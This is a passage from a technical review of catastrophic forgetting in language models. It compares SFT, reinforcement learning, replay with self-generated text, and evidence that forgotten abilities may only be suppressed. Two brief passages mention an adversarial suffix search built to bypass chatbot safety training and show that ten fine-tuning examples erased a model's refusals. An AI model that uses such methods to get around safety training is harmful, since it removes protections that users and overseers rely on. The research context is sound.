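| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, previously the worst case for SFT, smaller steps removed the forgetting and also improved the new skill. The answers still came from another model, so off-policy data alone can't have caused the forgetting. GRPO kept an advantage with the 1-billion-parameter model, although it also learned less on IFEval.

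The larger-step runs used the learning rates in the training script that Chen and colleagues released. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this was 0.00005, ten times the rate given in their paper. They probably used the script's rate, since it reproduced heavy forgetting, whereas SFT on IFEval at the paper's rate, with smaller batches, lost only 1.6 points. GRPO ran at 0.000005 in the repeated experiments, a tenth of the rate in the SFT runs with heavy forgetting.

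Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT from 0.0001 to 0.00001 and found less forgetting, but the model then fell short on the target task, even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues reduced both the learning rate and the batch size. With the same number of passes, batches of 16 give eight times as many updates as batches of 128, so the model can still change enough even though each update is small. However, they did not rerun Self-SFT, and they too found that an extra pass at a low rate couldn't fully match the gains from a higher rate.

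For a fair comparison, SFT and SDFT each used the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old ones. The old tasks covered nine areas, including code, mathematics and safety.

| New task for Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, gain | SFT, loss on old tasks | SDFT, gain | SDFT, loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
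| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT nearly matched SDFT on the first two tasks but not on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT could also be trained at a wider range of learning rates without severe forgetting. But it still forgot. When Joshi and colleagues chose its settings by performance on the new task alone, it lost another 3.1 points on old tasks and gained only 0.1 more on the bar exam.

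Choosing settings this way requires testing old abilities, which takes time and depends on knowing which abilities matter. Neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the parameters had moved gave a warning sign during training. However, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as testing all nine areas. A search that tried only 4 of the 21 SFT settings found the best setting for science and for tool use. For the bar exam, it found a setting that scored 2.7 points below the best on the combined measure.

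All these forgetting scores include free-running tests, so exposure bias may account for part of the losses. At the highest learning rate, scores on free-form tests fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on fixed-option tests fell by only 3 to 8. Fixed options keep the model's own mistakes out of the prefix, much as correct prefixes do. But the two groups also test different skills, so the gap alone can't show how much of the loss comes from exposure bias.

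### Who writes the text and how large the steps are

Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change many things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed them one at a time in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. Small Llama and Qwen students learned from larger teachers of the same family. Either the student or the teacher wrote the training answers, and the teacher supplied the target probabilities for every next word. The researchers tested each source of answers with both directions of KL divergence and two learning rates.

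At a learning rate of 0.00001, the students' average score on old tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model had generated the text. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks was between 71 and 73 per cent in every version, so the lower rate barely affected it. Across a wider range of rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own in nearly every comparison.

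Piskorz and colleagues changed only the prefixes, and the targets always came from the teacher. Chen and colleagues also changed the targets, replacing another model's answers with the student's own. Both findings can therefore be right, since self-generated prefixes may do little to prevent forgetting, while self-generated targets may help because they require smaller changes to the model. The studies also differ in that Piskorz and colleagues used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and compared forms of distillation, not SFT with reinforcement learning.

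Two theoretical papers from October 2026 explain why training on another writer's answers could do harm even when every answer is right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* shows in a very simple model that SFT also learns the style of the examples, and that fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this under idealised conditions because it does not favour one correct wording over another. *Learning without Overwriting* derives a related result for reasoning, in which SFT drives the probability of old solution paths towards zero if they conflict with the new ones, while self-distillation confines its changes to a few steps. The reruns with smaller training steps show that severe forgetting is not inevitable in practice.

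Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the learning rate. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the standard method collapsed at rates of 0.000003 and above, though replay made larger rates usable. Developers who use reinforcement learning may therefore need low learning rates anyway, which could partly explain its reputation for preserving old abilities.

Differences in learning rate and in how runs were chosen can't fully explain why SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. The paper used similar learning rates for both methods, from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning and up to 0.00009 for SFT, and compared the best trade-offs from dozens of runs instead of the runs with the highest new scores. These ranges included settings close to those that later worked well for Joshi and colleagues. On science questions from the same source, *RL's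 Razor* found that SFT reached high accuracy only with substantial forgetting in Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, yet Joshi and colleagues lost only 1.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. They report similar trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting in the SDFT experiments and don't know the reason.

Defenders of on-policy training can still argue that it is safer when nobody tunes for retention, and that it keeps an advantage on some tasks, such as the bar exam. It may also teach more general skills. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, student models trained on their own text did 10 to 15 per cent better on a harder version of Countdown, though the advantage didn't reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. Critics can argue that a model can learn from answers it didn't generate and forget almost nothing, and that training on its own answers doesn't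 protect it from training steps that are too large.

The contrast between Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT remains the best evidence that answers need to be current, since the model writes its own targets in both. But Chen and colleagues trained Self-SFT for two passes over the same answers, while they trained Iterative-SFT on new answers each round for as many rounds as it took to match SFT. New answers keep the data on-policy, but they also prevent memorisation. A fairer test would give Self-SFT as many answers as Iterative-SFT, all from the starting model, use each one once, and keep the learning rate and number of updates the same. If Self-SFT still forgot more, its outdated answers would be the cause.

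## Self-generated text as rehearsal of old knowledge

Replay, or rehearsal, mixes old training examples with new ones so that a network keeps training on what it has already learned. *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal* (Robins, 1995) introduces pseudorehearsal for cases where the old examples are no longer available. Before learning anything new, the network receives random inputs and produces an output for each one. It then trains on these input-output pairs together with the new items. Robins found that this greatly reduced forgetting, even though the random inputs were not the items the network had originally learned.

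The two-parameter model from the 1989 section shows when this works. Its output is $ax_1+bx_2$, with $a=1$ and $b=1$ initially. Training on the new task alone moved $a$ to 3, which changed the answer to the old question, (1, 1), from 2 to 4. The table shows the results when training also includes one random input labelled by the original model.

| Random input | Original model's label | $a$ and $b$ after training | Answer to the old question |
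|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 and −1 | 2 (correct) |

The input (2, 2) fully protects the old answer because its output depends on the same combination of parameters, $a+b$. The output for (0, 1) depends only on $b$, so that input gives no protection.

Random strings of words would be poor rehearsal data for a language model, since they don't resemble any text the model has to handle. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) note in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* that earlier work on classifiers trained a second network to generate stand-ins for the old data. A language model doesn't need a second network because it can generate the inputs itself.

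### A penalty on the model's own text

Marek and colleagues add a replay loss to the loss on the new task:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

A frozen copy of the original model generates the replay text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that text in training. In the next-token version, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the ordinary training loss on this text. In the KL version, it is the forward KL divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token to the current model's.

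The two versions have the same gradient on average, but the next-token version is noisier. It raises the score of whichever token the frozen copy sampled, even where training has not yet changed the model's probabilities and the KL version has zero gradient.

In the smallest experiment, a Transformer with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in turn: adding them, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which drops any thousands from the sum. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned each new one, much as a network in 1989 forgot the ones addition facts when it learned the twos. For replay, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples from the old tasks.

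A more realistic test used a model with 205 million parameters, trained first on 30 billion tokens of general web text and then several times on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting general text. LoRA taught it less mathematics and caused more forgetting. With $\lambda=10$, the KL version caused the least forgetting, whether the replay text came from the original corpus or from the model, and the next-token version was only slightly worse. The loss on general text was measured with correct prefixes, so exposure bias can't explain these differences.

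Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct posed two further problems. Its pretraining text isn't public, and as a chat model it normally writes only in reply to a user. Marek and colleagues gave it only the token that marks the start of a text, and it wrote the kind of text found in pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

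The KL version almost eliminated forgetting with this self-generated text, and it worked equally well with text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. But the next-token version with the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn a second unfamiliar distribution on top of Verilog. The next-token version takes both prefixes and targets from the OLMo text, while the KL version takes only the prefixes and uses Llama's own probabilities as targets.

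All three tests of forgetting were multiple-choice, which may have hidden some of the damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models' scores on MMLU, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, barely changed, but their scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. The Verilog experiment therefore doesn't show that Llama could still write good answers.

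### Replay as a fuller version of EWC

For small changes to the parameters, the KL version of replay closely resembles elastic weight consolidation. Shi and colleagues show that the replay loss is then approximately

$$L_{\text{replay}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the parameters since the start. $H$ is the full Fisher information matrix, calculated on the replayed text. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, which left both tasks unsolved in the two-parameter model. Replaying (2, 2) let $b$ fall as $a$ rose, which solved both.

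Replay doesn't need to calculate or store the matrix. It also remeasures the change in the model's predictions at every step, so it still works far from the starting point, where EWC's estimates become unreliable. But the model has to process extra text throughout training.

### Models with no room left

Even perfect replay can't preserve everything if the model lacks the capacity for both old and new knowledge. Suppose the two-parameter model must keep its original answers to (1, 1) and (0, 1) and also learn the new answer to (1, 0). No choice of the two parameters meets all three requirements, and the best compromise, $a=2.33$ and $b=0.33$, gets every answer wrong by two thirds.

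Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would limit a model with 6 million parameters to about 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens of text per parameter and another on 17,000 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ only shifted the balance between the two.

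Another test supports capacity as the cause. Marek and colleagues trained their small model to its limit on mixtures of English and Spanish from the start, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. Training order can't explain this result, although it caused the forgetting in the 1989 arithmetic network.

A weak penalty let every model, regardless of size, reach a target loss on the new language, but the models forgot severely. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss, though replay mattered more than size.

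This could matter in practice, because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, with spare capacity inferred from model size and pretraining loss rather than measured. It is unclear how close a model with billions of parameters comes to the limit.

### Why replay permits larger training steps

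Lower learning rates greatly reduced the forgetting that Joshi and colleagues found in SFT, but they also slow training. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, cutting the learning rate to a tenth meant training took about ten times as many steps to reach the same loss on the new text. Below a certain rate, further reductions lengthen training without reducing forgetting.

Replay allows a higher learning rate because it corrects the damage from one step in the steps that follow. Suppose the two-parameter model is trained with a step size of 0.5 while also replaying its own answer to (1, 1), which is 2. The first step changes that answer to 3, as it would without replay, because the replay loss starts at zero and has no gradient. The replay loss then brings the answer back to 2 over later steps, while the new answer approaches 3. Without replay, the old answer would continue to 4.

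To save time, Marek and colleagues put new and replayed text in the same batch and used a single next-token loss for both. The extra text means each step takes more computation, but a higher learning rate reduced the number of steps enough to shorten training overall, with little forgetting.

### Dialogues the model writes with itself

In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method they call SA-SFT. Before fine-tuning, the model writes a user's question and then answers it. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models write a question when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. Llama 2 models received the instruction "Give me some questions about everyday life". The dialogues are added to the training data unfiltered, and training uses the ordinary SFT loss with no separate penalty.

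The new training data was 10,000 examples of question answering, question writing, sentiment analysis, summarisation and translation, plus 10,000 dialogues generated by the model being trained. Sun and colleagues compared this with training on the tasks alone, freezing the model's lowest six layers, and adding the same number of examples from two public collections, Alpaca and UltraChat. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B with all parameters trained. The new-task score measures word overlap with reference answers.

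| Training | New tasks | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 82.0 | 74.1 |
| Tasks only | 52.8 | 74.6 | 53.9 |
| Tasks, lowest layers frozen | 30.7 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| Tasks and Alpaca | 52.8 | 72.6 | 56.8 |
| Tasks and UltraChat | 52.7 | 73.0 | 59.9 |
| Tasks and self-dialogues | 52.9 | 82.5 | 68.5 |

SA-SFT scored best in 40 of 50 comparisons, which covered five models, five tests of old abilities and two kinds of training (full and LoRA). Many of these margins were under a point, especially on MMLU and a medical text test, where few methods did much harm. The protection was also far from complete in older models. Llama 2 7B fell from 44.6 to 0.7 on IFEval after full training on the tasks alone, and adding self-dialogues raised the score only to 25.1.

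Full training used a learning rate of 0.00001, at which Joshi and colleagues had seen little forgetting from SFT. Shi and colleagues used the same rate and also saw large losses. A low rate therefore does not always prevent forgetting, and the damage at a given rate may depend on the new material.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the dialogues. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, scored 65.6 on GSM8K after training on the tasks alone and 74.2 when its own dialogues were added. It scored 72.8 with dialogues from Llama 3 70B, 62.4 with those from Qwen2.5-7B, and 50.3 with those from Llama 2 7B. The last two scores are lower than with no replay, which also happened with the OLMo text.

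### Why the same kind of text can protect or harm

Lu's Qwen3-32B got worse after training on only its own answers, yet self-generated text protects models in all these rehearsal experiments. Much of this apparent conflict comes from comparing against different baselines. Self-training starts from an intact model, and on average the model's own unfiltered answers give it nothing new to learn, so noise and memorisation can only move it away from its original behaviour. In rehearsal, the new task is already changing that behaviour, and training on the same answers helps restore it. The self-generated text may do a little harm in both cases, but in rehearsal it prevents much more harm than it causes.

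The results from Thinking Machines fit this account, since Qwen3-8B's own chat answers prevented most but not all of the forgetting while it learned company documents. Sun and colleagues' dialogues also protected old abilities, even though they trained on each one three times, and similar repetition had made Sumit and colleagues' model overconfident.

This doesn't explain why some self-generated text protects against forgetting much better than other text. Shi and colleagues tested several kinds in otherwise similar training runs, in which models learned 9,600 questions and answers from technical documents or biomedical articles. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score across five tests, three models and both subjects.

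| Text used for replay | Target | Forgetting | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| The new answers themselves | Full distributions | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| Model's text from a bare start token | Full distributions | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| Dataset's answers to general instructions | Single words | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| Model's answers to general instructions | Single words | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| Model's answers to general instructions | Full distributions | 2.4 | −2.6 |

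The models learned about the same number of new facts in every version, so the better protection did not come from learning less.

### Coverage of the old distribution

One explanation is that replay protects an ability only if the text covers the situations in which the model uses it. The table supports this, since replay on the new answers helped little, and general instructions worked better than text generated from a bare start token, which contains no conversations in the chat format. The instructions and the start-token text had the same number of tokens, so quantity can't explain the difference between them. The new answers had only about a tenth as many, which may partly explain their poor result. The instructions also covered mathematics, code and instruction-following, much like the tests, and Shi and colleagues did not test abilities that the instructions left out, such as safe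 behaviour.

Bansal and Sanghavi found the same pattern when they taught mathematics to OLMo-1B. Each of the last three versions below added as much replay text as there was new material.

| Replay text | Average on old tasks | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Model's answers to the new questions | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Real pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
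| Model's text from a bare start token | 27.4 | 26.0 |

With a tenth as much text generated from a bare start token, the model still scored 27.6 on old tasks and 28.4 in mathematics. Rehearsing on its own answers to the new questions did worse, partly because of coverage and partly because the training data then paired each question with both a correct solution and the model's own, often wrong, attempt. The targets therefore conflicted, as they do in scheduled sampling.

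Real pretraining text covers the old distribution by definition, so coverage can't explain its poor result. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that such text is too noisy. It also differs from what the model would have generated, so training on it with the next-token loss pushes the model to change as well as to retain what it knows. Marek and colleagues found that real and self-generated text worked equally well with the KL version, where the original model supplies the targets for both.

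Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence against topic coverage as the explanation for the dialogues' benefit. Only about 5 per cent of Llama 3 8B's dialogues involved mathematics, logic or code. Llama scored 73.7 on GSM8K when all of these were removed, 74.2 with the full set and 65.6 with no dialogues. Removing them made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B either. But adding real GSM8K training problems led to a sharp early drop from which Llama had not fully recovered by the end of training.

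They conclude that much forgetting comes from adapting to an unfamiliar style, and that any text in the model's own style counteracts it. Both sets of results make sense if replay has to cover how a model is used more than the subjects it has learned. Everyday dialogues rehearse the model's usual way of answering a user, which it also needs for mathematics problems. Facts may be different, since rehearsing the style of an answer doesn't rehearse recalling a particular date.

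Nor does poor coverage explain Lu's result, because the Tulu 3 prompts were broad and included instruction-following, the ability that got worse.

### A separate loss for the new task

In rehearsal, one set of examples teaches the new task and another preserves the old abilities, so developers can adjust the balance. Shi and colleagues gave replay a weight of 0.25. At a weight of 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less, but its gain on the new facts fell by a quarter. In self-SFT, the same examples, the model's correct answers, have to teach the new task and keep the model close to its old behaviour, and they include none from other tasks.

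The separate loss on the new task causes the forgetting, so it doesn't protect old knowledge by itself. Leaving it out doesn't always do much harm either, since accuracy barely changed when Sumit and colleagues trained a model only on its own trivia answers. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would apply the replay loss with and without the new task, using the same text and settings, and compare both results with the untouched model.

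### Full distributions or single words

Using full distributions as targets removes the noise from sampling words. Shi and colleagues show that at the starting point the KL loss has a gradient of exactly zero for every prefix, not just on average. A model trained on that loss alone would therefore not change unless something else moved its parameters, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks them.

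When the model wrote the rehearsal text, training on full distributions instead of single words removed noise but reduced forgetting only slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.4. Marek and colleagues found a larger advantage for full distributions in the Verilog experiment, which they attribute to small batches, where less of the noise averages out. Full distributions matter most when the text comes from elsewhere, because they keep the original model's predictions as the target.

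Noise should matter more in pure self-training, where no new task outweighs it. Sumit and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their model kept 85.6 per cent of its entropy per round when it trained twice on one exact sample per question, 90.2 per cent with two samples, and 91.9 per cent with four. Using more samples brings the targets closer to the full distribution, but it also meant more training steps, and the figures for one and four samples come from single runs. Repeating Lu's experiment with the same answers but full distributions as targets would show how much of the drop on IFEval came from training on single sampled words.

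## Whether a forgotten ability is lost or only unused

A model that fails an old task after further training may have lost the ability or may only have stopped using it. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, call the second case pseudo forgetting. To look for it, they gave models the beginning of a correct answer and let them finish it. Correct prefixes, which had revealed a loss in the 2021 translation tests, serve here as evidence that an ability survives.

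### Partial answers and meaningless suffixes

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen2, Mistral and Llama 2 families, on fifteen classification tasks in sequence. Each training example included a written explanation of the answer, called a rationale. By the end, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen from its peak by an average of 53 points for Qwen2-0.5B, 30 for Mistral-7B and 12 to 18 for the other three. Some mistakes were answers to the wrong task. For example, one model that had since learned to sort questions by topic replied "Health and Wellness" when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

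In the first experiment, the models received the question and the opening words of a correct rationale. With a long enough opening, they regained their old accuracy on MNLI and RTE, two tests of whether one text follows from another. To check how much the openings revealed, the researchers took 100 rationales from each test and had GPT-4o judge whether the right answer followed directly from their openings.

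| Model | Share of rationale needed for full recovery | Openings of that length that give the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 40% | 24.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 50% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 80% | not measured |

Full recovery is therefore weak evidence that the ability was only unused, especially for the smaller models. When the openings contained a fifth of the rationale, only 4.5 per cent of them revealed the answer, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models recovered only part of their accuracy.

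Some of that partial recovery could come from guessing. An opening such as "To establish the logical relationship between the two sentences" identifies the task. A model that answers with topics scores zero, but if the opening leads it to choose among "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", it can get a third of the questions right by chance. The openings may also contain subtler hints, because Llama-3.1-70B already had the right answers when it wrote the rationales.

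The second experiment added a meaningless suffix to the question instead. An automated search, originally developed to get around the safety training of chatbots, replaced tokens in the suffix to make a chosen target text more likely. The resulting suffixes were mostly exclamation marks and stray words. For each task, Sun and colleagues selected 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before forgetting and incorrectly afterwards. The share it answered correctly with the suffix, which they called the recovery rate, exceeded 90 per cent and reached 100 per cent for Mistral-7B on MNLI.

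This selection favours recovery. The model starts at zero on these questions, so a changed answer can only raise the rate, and new mistakes on other questions don't count. A bigger problem is that the search used the right answer to produce a separate suffix for each question. One of the three target texts stated the answer. A search that can make a model write "entailment" where that is correct might also make it do so where it is wrong. The other two targets were the first fifth of a rationale, which reveals less, but those rationales also led to the right answer. Searching for suffixes that produce wrong answers would show how much a suffix can force. It would be better still to find one suffix on some questions and test it on others.

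The suffixes also did little to bring back the old rationales. On MNLI, the word overlap between the model's rationales and those it wrote before forgetting was 0.28 without a suffix and 0.29 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.44 for models trained with replay and 0.66 for paraphrases of the old rationales.

### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, attribute such failures to the model misidentifying the task. In their account, a model first infers the task from the prompt and then applies the matching ability, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to infer a task like those in the new data. Rewording the prompt to look less like that data, for instance by translating it into another language, can bring the old ability back.

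Sun and colleagues express a similar idea as

$$P(r\mid i)=\sum_c P(r\mid c)\,P(c\mid i)$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $r$ the response and $c$ an ability the model could use. Suppose the model selects the right ability 90 per cent of the time and then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while other abilities never give the right answer. Its accuracy is 81 per cent. If either figure drops to 10 per cent, accuracy falls to 9 per cent, so the score can't show which one changed. A better prompt can repair the selection but not a damaged ability.

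A short prefix may help so much because the opening of an answer largely determines which task the model performs. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's alignment with a task often depends on only the first few tokens of its output, so disrupting them makes knowledge the model still has look lost. Exposure bias would make this worse, since a model that starts by discussing health topics must then continue from that text.

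Earlier experiments on small models suggested that abilities can survive fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an old ability. Removing a few weights or neurons, or briefly retraining on the old data, made the models use the ability again.

### Testing facts that the help doesn't contain

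Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people to avoid giving answers away. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, then trained it to answer questions about them, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

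The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that had lost these facts would have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100 per cent when the retraining began after those 150 steps, and 96 per cent when it began at the end of the last stage. The facts were still stored, but the model needed a full pass through half the old questions before it could recall them.

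The safety experiment is less convincing. Ten training examples lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score for refusing harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99 per cent. But a model that had simply learned to refuse every request would score equally well.

### Evidence for overwriting

The case for real loss is strongest in image recognition. Researchers often freeze a network that has forgotten a task and train a new output layer, called a linear probe, on the old data. The probe recovers much of the lost accuracy. Some took this as proof that the network's internal representations had lost very little.

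In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) trained one network on 19 image tasks in sequence and another on the same sequence with one task left out, then fitted a probe for the omitted task to both. For the first nine tasks, the probe was 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate on the network that had learned the task when tested immediately after that training, but only 0 to 2 points more accurate at the end of the sequence. Almost everything the probe recovered at the end could therefore have come from training on the other tasks.

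They also measure forgetting relative to what the network had gained:

$$\text{relative forgetting}=\frac{\text{accuracy after learning}-\text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy after learning}-\text{accuracy before}}$$

If training raises a probe's accuracy from 70 to 85 per cent and it later falls to 72, the drop is only 13 points, but that is 87 per cent of the gain. Measured as a share of the gain, forgetting was about as severe in representations as in outputs, except on the first few tasks.

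This result doesn't undermine the biography experiment, because a model can't learn one invented person's birthday from another's, whereas different images share edges and shapes. It is a more serious challenge to claims about general skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, because a model can also learn these skills from other material.

The evidence for overwriting in language models is less direct. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that its answers depended on. After two passes through the training data, the model trained with SFT still used 59.0 per cent of the original model's heads, and the one trained with reinforcement learning used 72.5 per cent. They suggest that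 SFT overwrites part of the old mechanism. But they identified the heads with questions from the new subject, so the change may be reorganisation for the new task. Under reinforcement learning, the share rose from 69.8 per cent after the first pass to 72.5 per cent after the second, which suggests that a head can drop out and return.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) finds that representations change most in the middle feed-forward layers. These changes don't prove that an ability is lost, since representations can shift together and remain distinguishable. Marek and colleagues found that overwriting is hardest to avoid in a model with no spare capacity.

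### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that a forgotten ability can be merely unused at one stage of training and lost at another. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer on invented biographies, then on facts about new people, with answers drawn from only part of the vocabulary. The model's recall of old facts whose answers fell outside that part collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

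They trace the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts in the same way. Suppose the right answer to an old question is Boston, and the model scores Boston 5, Denver 3 and Leeds 1. Only Leeds is an answer in the new facts. If training adds 6 to the score for Leeds on every question, the model answers "Leeds" but still ranks Boston above Denver. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in the trained Transformer and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

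Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts it had known before fine-tuning. They removed the strongest single direction from the update that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This largely reversed the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit used neither the old questions nor their answers, so it could not have supplied the answers to the model. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were compared at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more of the old ones.

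*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but it could still use a French passage to predict English text. That ability deteriorated mainly after step 100. If French returned to the training data before step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much less effective later. The paper suggests that when another prompt restores an ability, as in the work of Kotha and colleagues, the model is between these two stages.

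In their experiments with an artificial grammar, the two stages, suppression and erosion, depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Updates that keep pushing in one direction move a parameter by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while random updates partly cancel and move it by about $\eta\sqrt t$. The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for suppression and $1/\eta^2$ for erosion. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, the directed movement is the same but the random movement is 32 per cent as large. This may be one reason why lower learning rates protect old abilities. Palit and colleagues found that higher learning rates also deepen the initial collapse, so some of the extra forgetting at those rates may be reversible.

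### Controls for a correct prefix

A fair test has to prompt the model to use the ability without giving it the answer. One control is to vary the length of the prefix and measure how often prefixes of each length reveal the answer. If accuracy recovers while the prefixes still reveal almost nothing, the model is probably producing the rest itself. If accuracy rises only as the prefixes reveal more, the improvement may come from what they reveal.

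Another control takes the prefix from an unrelated problem of the same type. This prefix can indicate the task and the answer style but contains nothing about the question being tested. If it works as well as the matching prefix, the model's failure was mainly in identifying which task to perform.

The most useful control gives the same prefix to a model that never learned the task. Let $O$ be the accuracy of the original model, $F$ that of the model after forgetting and $N$ that of the model that never learned the task, all with the same prefix. The share of the learned ability that survives is then roughly

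$$\frac{F-N}{O-N}$$

If the three accuracies are 88, 75 and 45 per cent, the share that survived is (75 − 45)/(88 − 45), or 70 per cent. This share covers only what the task training added, because a pretrained model may already be able to do part of the task. Without the third model, one might compare 75 with 88 and conclude that 85 per cent had survived. Sun and colleagues varied the length of their prefixes but report neither of the other controls.

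If a model finishes correctly even once from a correct prefix that doesn't give the answer away, it still has what it needs to finish, though it may not be able to start correctly on its own. If it fails after a correct prefix, its own earlier mistakes can't be the cause. This failure doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because another prompt or a little retraining might still restore it. In the bilingual experiment, the model got worse early on at predicting French text from correct French prefixes, but it could still recover its French immediately.

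The same limit applies to the fall in BLEU with correct prefixes after scheduled sampling. It suggests that the models had become worse at continuing human translations, but not that the skill had been erased. Briefly training them with teacher forcing again could help to show whether it had. If they regained their old scores on new sentences much faster than they had first reached them, most of the skill was probably still there.
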